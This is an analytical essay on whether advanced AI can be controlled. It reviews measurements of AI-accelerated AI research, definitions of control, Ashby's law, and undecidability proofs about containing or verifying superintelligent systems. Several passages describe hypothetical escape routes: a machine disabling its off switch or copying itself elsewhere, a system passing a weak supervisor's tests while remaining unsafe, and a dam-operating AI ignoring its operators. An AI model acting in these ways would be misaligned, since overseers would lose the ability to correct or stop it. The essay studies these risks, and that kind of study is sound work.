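Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have tried to measure something very close to k. In place of intelligence they use algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the equivalent of k is well below 1. AI research has an extra loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help people find better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough, progress will go on accelerating even without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

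(return to research) × (research gain from more capable AI) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. On that scale the last term is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5).

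One estimate of the loop's actual strength compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which puts the loop's strength at roughly 0.6, when it needs to exceed 1.

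Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic claimed in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more of Anthropic's figures. Each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in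 2024, and in April a Claude model beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of their research decisions.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since bad programs are often longer than good ones. Staff's own estimates of their productivity aren't much better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and considered it weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though the programmers believed they were working faster.

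METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because METR is an outside organisation and saw results from unreleased models. It estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but concluded that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

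The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks newer results from unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, a pattern that the public models alone could fit.

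Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders must take much of METR's assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits if investors believe its products are improving ever faster.

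If METR is right, AI is already accelerating AI research, but the acceleration may not yet be self-sustaining, since the industry has also been adding people and chips. The latest staff reports suggest that it could be close to that threshold. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles every five ECI points, so if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, these reports would mean that the acceleration is already self-sustaining. However, they come from informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence.

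Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that people could be 12 times as productive while progress is only 1.9 times as fast because AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't directly supply more chips or data. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the effect. If 48 per cent of the development process gets no help from AI and the rest goes 12 times as fast, the whole process goes 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. The figures are too rough to show that such a ceiling exists, but a twofold acceleration is compatible with a ceiling not far above that.

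Computing power is the most obvious possible limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If cleverer researchers need more experiments, they will soon be waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for delay. A better model can't speed up research until its developers have finished training it and started to use it, so the longer this takes, the more slowly AI can improve itself.

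AI also helps with some parts of research much more than others. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them and 25 per cent in writing code to run finished models. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce growth spurts that fade. For example, if two steps cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by only half. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in software, mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check than in all areas. Progress of that kind could be very fast without producing a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

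In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nonetheless thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, believes Anthropic has also crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

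### Progress without an explosion

As Hankins acknowledged, Harris's argument doesn't require exponential self-improvement, only that AI keep getting better. Human researchers have kept improving it so far. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that each year language models have needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same level of performance. Together, these trends are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in computing power every year.

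They can't continue at this rate for long. Fourfold annual growth amounts to about a millionfold in ten years, which no economy could pay for unless chips became enormously cheaper. Improvements in algorithms may slow too, because some seem to depend on ever larger training runs. Data centres also face local opposition, which Cunningham and colleagues report led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

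A slowdown would give people more time to work on control, but premise 2 would be false only if improvement stopped permanently before reaching superintelligence. Cost is unlikely to prevent machines from ever matching people, since the brain shows that human-level thought is possible on 20 watts. No one knows how much more it would cost to go far beyond human intelligence.

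## What it means to control a superintelligence

Harris's fourth premise is that nobody knows an adequate way to constrain a superintelligence. What counts as adequate depends on what people want from the constraints. They might want a machine that carries out every order to the letter, a reliable off switch, or only for humanity to go on running its own affairs. Literal obedience to every order is impossible for a trivial reason, but the other two are much harder to rule out.

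### Four ways to stop a car

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Type of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | The passenger decides everything |
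| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | The passenger decides whether to stop, and the car decides where |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop | The passenger has a purpose, and the car works out what it is and how to serve it |
| Delegated | Stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would do the passenger good | The car decides everything |

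The passenger makes the most decisions in the explicitly controlled car, which is also the one that could get them killed. Further down the table, the car has to understand more and the passenger makes fewer decisions.

Yampolskiy claims that no type of control gives people both control and safety. Humans in charge can give contradictory or malicious orders, but if the AI is in charge, people have no power over how it treats them, even if it is kind. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

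People can limit the danger of malicious orders without handing every decision to the machine. A speed limiter stops all drivers from doing 150 miles an hour, but they still choose where to go. Yampolskiy's choice between a machine that anyone can misuse and one that nobody controls leaves out most of the arrangements people make with dangerous tools.

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is stronger. He considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that a machine serving this improved humanity might impose values that nobody alive today accepts, which he thinks would amount to replacing us. He goes too far when he adds that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. A doctor who shares her patient's wish to get better is still useful because she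 knows more medicine.

### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modeled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" An action complies with this order only if it doesn't comply, so no action can comply. Yampolskiy concludes that whatever the AI does, it is not obeying and is therefore out of control.

Yampolskiy is right that no machine can obey everything that has the grammatical form of an order. But this has nothing to do with intelligence, because a private could not obey a sergeant who shouted "Disobey!" either. Yampolskiy accepts that a simple noughts and crosses program is fully controllable, since people can check its source code. Suppose the programmer adds a command box, and typing "Disobey!" into it produces an error message. The program is no more dangerous than before, and it would be odd to say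 that its owner has lost control of it.

Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from orders that merely can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two differ logically, but no behaviour would count as complying with either, so a machine's failure to comply is no evidence that anyone has lost control of it. The paradox doesn't affect explicit control if that means the machine carries out every order that can be carried out.

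The paradox is even weaker against the other types of control. A car under implicit or aligned control could ask what the passenger meant. Yampolskiy doesn't claim otherwise, and he uses different arguments against those types.

A similar order, "Ignore everything I tell you from now on," isn't paradoxical but causes more trouble, because a machine that obeys it is no longer under the speaker's control. If the speaker shouts "Stop!" a minute later, the machine has to break one of the two orders. Its makers could rule in advance that nothing can cancel the power to stop it. This would take one option away from the people in charge so that they keep the rest, much as some constitutions forbid an elected government to abolish elections.

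### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people want to achieve, whereas most writers on the subject start with the machine. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though it happens every day as everyone would wish. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, because even a winner could not win reliably. An order that nobody could obey, such as "Disobey!", is not a plausibly attainable goal, so the fact that it can't be obeyed doesn't show a lack of control in this sense.

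Chin and colleagues think that control has four requirements, which they illustrate with a company that delivers parcels by lorry.

1. The company must be able to set goals and change them. If a storm closes the road, it might decide to send the parcels another way or to cancel the delivery.
2. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It has to learn about the closed road, choose a response and get the message to the driver, and then find out whether the response worked.
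3. It needs enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in its way. A company with one lorry and one route can know all about the storm and still be helpless.
4. The goals of its parts must fit its own goals where the two meet. The driver has to want to reach the right address on time. Whether the driver also wants to learn the guitar is of no concern to the company.

A company can control its deliveries without doing the driving. People could in principle be in control in the same way while a superintelligence chose the means. They could also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges can then no longer reliably achieve what courts are for, even though the AI has not taken over the courts.

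Under this definition, people can count as being in control because they want less, which keeps their goals attainable. Imagine a kindly superintelligence that looks after humanity as a good zoo looks after its animals. People choose their dinners and hobbies, nobody sets a goal that the superintelligence would block, and everyone reliably gets what they aim for. Most of us would not say that humanity was in control. Chin and colleagues can partly avoid this result, because they insist on asking who is in control and at what level, and they allow that someone can be in control of one goal but not another, as when the people in this example control their dinners but not their future.

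### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses for the number of disturbances it must counteract. Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose the weather can cool a room by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees, and a heater has three settings, which warm the room by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The heater can exactly cancel cooling of up to 2 degrees. If the weather cools the room by 3 or 4 degrees, even the best setting leaves it 1 or 2 degrees too cold. A heater with five settings, from 0 to 4 degrees, could keep the temperature constant.

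More generally, suppose that any given response produces a different outcome for every disturbance. Then a regulator with R responses cannot reduce D disturbances to fewer than D/R outcomes. In the example, 5/3 is about 1.7, so the room must have at least two different temperatures over the five kinds of weather. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a fuller version:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

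Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of responses, all on a logarithmic scale. K is buffering, protection that works without the regulator choosing anything. If the walls are thick enough to keep out the cold in the two worst kinds of weather, only three disturbances reach the room and the three settings are enough.

Yampolskiy cites Ashby's law as part of his evidence that people can't control AI. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a stronger version of the law, that the controller of a complex system must be at least as complex as the system. If this were always true, people would have little hope of controlling a superintelligence, which would presumably be more complex than they are.

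But it isn't always true. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects a similar strengthening of the law because it ignores buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison. The bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, but this is normally enough to get it through a complicated environment. How one counts the disturbances also matters a great deal, as *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out. A zoo doesn't need a separate response to each of a tiger's moods, because a fence can contain the tiger in all of them despite having no intelligence.

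The simple D/R calculation also doesn't apply to an off switch, because the switch produces the same outcome, an inactive machine, for every disturbance. One response can therefore stop a million different plans, though it also stops the useful work. Ashby's law doesn't imply that a less intelligent controller must fail.

The law does show how such a controller could fail. The switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the machine hasn't disabled the switch or copied itself elsewhere. Each way this can fail is another disturbance that needs its own response. A superintelligence trying to escape could probably think of disturbances that nobody had counted, as a strong chess player finds moves that a weaker one missed.

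Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument that a regulator which reacts only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat responds to heat loss only after the temperature falls, and if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no information to act on. These errors do little harm in a house because they are small and the thermostat can correct them. Yampolskiy thinks people will get only one chance with a self-improving superintelligence. If so, they can't rely on learning from their mistakes and must foresee the serious ones or keep them small.

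### Controllability and alignment

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a system as controllable if people can still reliably interrupt, override, redirect and restrict it while it is running. The system must also stay useful when nobody intervenes. Alignment concerns what the system tries to do, so a system can have either property without the other.

A system that operates the dams on a river might want what the residents want, which is plenty of water and no floods, but ignore its human operators because they sometimes open the wrong gate. This system is aligned, but nobody can stop it. As long as its aims don't change and its information is accurate, the residents may be better off than they were under the operators. If a software update changes its aims, or a faulty gauge gives it wrong readings, the residents cannot intervene.

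A program could sell worthless investments to pensioners and still halt the moment its owner types "stop". The owner would control it completely, despite its bad aims. The pensioners would lose their savings because the owner, happy with the results, would not stop it. A stop command protects people only from harm that someone who can use it notices in time and wants to prevent.

Alignment and control may be harder to separate in a superintelligence. A system with bad aims would have a reason to make sure that nobody could stop it. An aligned system might accept being stopped because people want to keep that power, or it might decide that people would be better off without that power. The outcome depends on whether the system counts people's wish to stay in charge among the wishes it serves, and on how much weight it gives that wish when people are about to make a mistake.

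Alignment alone could solve the control problem if it were certain to last. Controllability is valuable mainly because nobody can be certain of this, and people can still correct a controllable system if its alignment fails.

### How much control, and over what?

Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has absolute control over anything, because no goal is certain, no control loop is flawless and no one has a response to every possible disturbance. A shepherd with a dog has enough control to move a flock of sheep to another field without controlling each sheep.

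Yampolskiy doesn't think partial control is good enough for superintelligence. He accepts that people could trade some of a system's capability for more control, and that the result could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk. But he writes that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". His proof therefore concerns whether people can have both control and safety with 100 per cent certainty.

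Partial control of a superintelligence can be anything from nearly useless to very good, depending on how much risk remains. If the chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one (0.99¹⁰⁰). That failure rate might be acceptable for a boiler, but it is far too high for a superintelligence. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through the century rises to about 90 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is about 99 per cent. Governments don't have completely certain control of their nuclear weapons either, but the safeguards on those weapons are still worth having.

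If control means being certain that nothing will go wrong, nobody can control a superintelligence, but by that standard nobody can control a boiler either. If it means making the risk low enough to accept, the answer depends on how such machines would work and what methods people find.

Control over a system is also different from control over humanity's future. Suppose one government builds a superintelligence that follows its orders perfectly, and uses it to rule everyone else. The system is under control, but most of humanity has lost control of its future. A remedy would be democratic oversight of the government rather than better engineering of the system.

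People could even lose control of the future while every off switch still worked. Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, which warns that people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. If a superintelligence ran the farms, hospitals and power stations, and no human remembered how to run them, people who shut it down would lose their food, medical care and electricity. Keeping human skills and backup systems in place could prevent some of this dependence, though it would sacrifice some efficiency.

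### Would it be wrong to control a mind?

Most writers on the control problem assume that control would be good if people could get it, but an NPR essay that the Boston public broadcaster GBH carried in 2015 disputes this. It argues that if machines can't have values, people are only trying to make safe appliances, and talk of giving them our values makes no sense. If machines can have values, it argues, they are persons with minds of their own, and imposing our values on them is a form of slavery.

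The dilemma depends on too quick a step from having goals to being a person. Chin and colleagues treat an AI as having goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, and changing its settings doesn't wrong it. A superintelligence might pursue much broader goals and still feel nothing. If it did have experiences and interests, the objection would be serious, though overriding an existing person's wishes is different from influencing what a new person will want. Parents routinely influence what their children will want, but they don't usually design a child to enjoy obeying them. Creating a willing servant may still be wrong in the way the essay describes.

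The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose 2022 argument Chin and colleagues discuss, objects to control on different grounds. People generally admire self-control and condemn one person's control over another. Nyholm suggests that control over an AI that works as an extension of its user could count as self-control, and so might be good in itself. He doubts that humanlike robots will ever be persons, but they can represent persons, and complete control over one could symbolise something close to slavery. Since it might also be unsafe not to control such robots, he recommends avoiding the human form unless there is a strong reason for it. Most of his objection would therefore not apply to a superintelligence that was just software in a data centre. The NPR essay's objection would still apply, because it is about minds and not appearances.

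In a 2023 reply, Daniela Vacek argued that nobody wants, or should want, complete control over an AI or another person. Complete control would defeat the purpose of having an intelligent helper, because the owner would have to direct every detail. People reasonably want considerable control, which she pointed out is often acceptable over other human beings. Teachers have it over pupils and employers over staff, within the limits of their roles. An employer may insist that the work gets done but should not interfere with an employee's religion.

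Vacek's examples show that controlling a mind isn't always wrong, but they don't straightforwardly justify controlling a superintelligence forever. Employees can resign and pupils grow up, whereas many proposals for controlling a superintelligence would make that control permanent. If such a machine turned out to be a person, its makers might need to offer it something in return, or might have a good reason not to build it.

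## Proofs that containment is impossible

Some computer scientists claim to have proved that no method could ever contain a superintelligence. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It got a lot of press attention, helped by the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which described controlling such a machine as "fundamentally impossible". If the claim is right, no future research can make Harris's fourth premise false. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a checker that has to judge every possible program, and containment may not require such a checker.

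### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It can be hard to tell which kind is running. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

He starts by assuming that someone has written a perfect checker. A programmer could then use this checker in another program, called Contrary, that works as follows.

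1. Contrary runs the checker on Contrary's own code.
2. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes round in a loop forever.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

Either answer is wrong, so the checker wasn't perfect. A cleverer checker wouldn't help, because the programmer could write a new Contrary for it.

The halting problem is therefore undecidable: no single procedure gives the right answer in every case in finite time. Many cases are still easy, such as the countdown. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but no amount of waiting shows that a program will run forever.

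In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, which are easy to check.

For example, someone who could tell whether any given program ever prints the number 7 could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, they would switch off its printing, add "print 7" at the end and determine whether the altered program ever prints 7. It does so if and only if the original stops.

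### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues make the same argument about harm instead of the number 7. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. Containing the machine takes two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks R when Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. Control depends on Harm, so they set out to prove that Harm is impossible to compute.

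The proof uses a third function, HaltHarm(T, I). For any program T and input I, it first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. The argument has five steps.

1. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans and people come to harm.
2. If T never stops on I, HaltHarm never reaches HarmHumans and nobody comes to harm.
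3. So Harm, applied to HaltHarm with T and I as its input, returns TRUE exactly if T stops on I.
4. A Harm function that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem.
5. Turing proved that nothing can solve it, so no Harm function is always right.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for this to work. It is enough that somebody could write it and give it to the checker.

The proof does not depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that none of them will set off a nuclear war. To extend the proof to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program it receives. They also assume that its inputs include all such programs and that at least one of its available operations harms humans.

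This assumption lets the proof apply to a single machine. Suppose engineers have built one superintelligence and know its exact code. If it will run any program it is given as input, it could be given HaltHarm, so no procedure can tell for every possible input whether the machine will do harm.

Using a second superintelligence as the checker would not get round the theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that any machine that obeys the laws of physics can compute only what a Turing machine can, though perhaps much faster. But Fox thinks Alfonseca and colleagues rely too much on Rice's theorem in applying it to properties such as "harm humans" and "display superintelligence". He finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. One reason for caution is that Rice's theorem is about what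 a program computes, whereas harm also depends on the surroundings. A command to open a valve could be routine in one factory and deadly in another. The five steps above don't use Rice's theorem, so they still hold for anyone who accepts their assumptions.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle called the busy beaver. The puzzle is to find which simple machine with a given number of internal states leaves the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. The five-state champion makes 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 there were still about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved to run forever. They argue that a superintelligence must be even harder to judge than these small machines.

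The point about difficulty is reasonable, but the puzzle also shows that undecidable problems can have solvable cases. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines and confirmed the champion. Some of those machines needed special arguments, and no method will work for machines of every size.

### The reply from Cambridge

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accept the theorem in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) but deny that it makes safety impossible. The theorem rules out a procedure that can judge every program, but engineers need to judge only the programs they intend to run. The researchers compare this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

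A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved much more substantial programs correct, including an operating system. They do this partly by writing the code so that it is easy to check, whereas a checker of arbitrary programs has to take the code as it comes. An architect can likewise choose a design whose strength she knows how to calculate, so she doesn't need a way to tell whether every possible pile of bricks will stand up.

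This doesn't answer the argument about a single superintelligence that runs every program it receives. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that ran every program it received would hardly be superintelligent. As Turing noted, humans can also follow any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing what to work on.

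CSER's reply is right in principle but doesn't fit well with how companies now build AI. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that current AI agents combine a language model with a computer on which the model can write and run programs. The language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, but the combination can run virtually any program. They describe an agent that runs one program, waits for it to finish and then runs a dangerous one. Like HaltHarm, this agent does damage if, and only if, the first program stops.

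Franco and Gershenson also consider agents with limited memory and running time. The safety of such an agent is decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method of deciding it can take impossibly long in the worst case. They add that agents that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, one agent might write programs but be unable to run them, while another runs what it receives but can't write anything. A company could check each of them alone, find no danger and still have a disaster when it connects them.

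A company could avoid the theorem by giving its agent a calculator and a fixed set of database searches instead of a programming language. The agent would be easier to check but much less useful, which is a drawback of CSER's solution. Alfonseca and colleagues think the loss of usefulness is too great. They note that formal verification has worked for restricted programs in areas such as train scheduling, but they doubt that anything so restricted could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't support this view, which is a judgement about which designs are useful.

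CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences and regards this as a great potential source of risk. It doesn't claim that advanced AI will be predictable in practice.

### Machines built to halt

HaltHarm is hard to check because T might run forever. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore propose building only AI systems that are certain to stop. They published the work in a journal as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

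"Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment" accepts that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It proposes starting from a few components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems with that property. A typical neural network, for example, always stops because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input. Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model keeps adding to its text until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit, such as a counter that forces it to shut down.

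If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, people could in principle test it on every input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice. A 40-character question takes up about 320 bits, which allows roughly 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible questions, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs. A judge function evaluates each output together with its input, then either passes the output on or replaces it with a harmless dummy. This doesn't require predicting what the system will do on other inputs. If the judge is always right and the system can't bypass it, no harmful output gets through.

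This escapes undecidability but moves the difficulty to the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical problem is defining the judge function, and that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it. A machine that always stops within a minute could still do a great deal of harm before it stops. The judge would also have to recognise harm in the work of a system much cleverer than its makers. And if the output is a program that someone intends to run, the judge has to answer the same question as Harm, unless it requires that program to have a time limit too.

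The guarantee of halting is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because every real computer has finite memory, so questions about what it will do are already decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues know this and want step limits low enough to make checking realistic, such as 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could complete 2⁸⁰ steps in about two weeks, but no computer could complete the larger number.

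### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that building machines to halt only postpones the problem. He accepts that people could in principle certify one fixed, finite machine, although this might take absurdly long. Chess is finite too, but it has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for anyone to check. His main objection is that certifying today's machine doesn't establish what it will become after it modifies itself.

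Gumbau Mezquita rules out any general method of certifying a system in advance for every finite configuration it might reach. The argument uses a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, who proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

He then treats self-modification as a function Φ that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program x, whether the modification preserves x's status, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because having its status preserved is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

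The proof needs several assumptions. One is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which is reasonable because there would otherwise be no danger. Another is that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe and remains so. This is odd, because such a program is harmless, but the proof works equally well if it counts as safe and remains so.

The most doubtful assumption is that programs with the same behaviour always have successors with the same behaviour, even if their code differs. Real self-modification doesn't obviously work like this. Two neural networks could give identical answers but have different weights, and further training might then make their answers differ. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a system that retrains itself or edits its own code, though a similar result may well hold for it.

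Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This doesn't follow, for the reason CSER gave in 2021. No algorithm can judge every self-modifying program, but people may still be able to prove something about a particular one. A program that replaces itself each night with a version that prints the next whole number never stops changing, but it is easy to prove it will never print a negative number.

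Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that this program isn't general, since he takes generality to include unrestricted self-modification. But a superintelligence only has to outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it could presumably do that without being free to rewrite its own safeguards. He notes that his theorem need not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, although he thinks this would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

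Developers could also stop the system after every change and check the new version before letting it run. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the check isn't guaranteed to succeed. That's true, but if it fails, the developers can keep the old version.

Whether his reply refutes Melo and colleagues depends on what the system can modify. If it can rewrite its step counter and output filter, their guarantee fails with the first modification. If it can modify neither, every new version still stops and every output still goes through the judge. Keeping a superintelligence away from its filter might be extremely hard, but that is a security problem that no theorem about computation settles.

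Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument against using one AI to supervise another. A supervisor strong enough to miss nothing is as hard to check as the system it supervises, so one that is easy to check will miss something. He gives the example of a weak supervisor that tests inputs 0 to t on day t. On that day, the system answers those inputs correctly and every later input wrongly, so it passes every test but is never safe.

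This supervisor fails because it checks only the program's answers, not its code. Anyone who reads a program that doubles whole numbers can see that its answers will always be even, without testing any of them. The example is still a fair warning about systems whose code nobody can interpret, because people may only be able to test them.

### Danger can be confirmed, but safety often can't

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more precise account of what checkers can and can't do. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether each may run. A machine must be able to check the gatekeeper's evidence in finite time. One of the gatekeeper's rules forbids any program from ever performing an operation he calls opening the safe.

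A breach of this rule is easy to confirm. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, anyone can prove it by running the program for 5,000 steps. It is much harder to prove that a program will never open the safe, because one that has left the safe closed for a million steps may open it at the next. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper with the right rulebook can eventually catch every unsafe program, but that no rulebook lets the gatekeeper certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

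Pérez-Acle's best example uses a famous unsolved problem. In 1742 the Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. His program does the following.

1. Start with n = 4.
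2. Look for two primes that add up to n.
3. If there are none, open the safe.
4. Otherwise, add 2 to n and go back to step 2.

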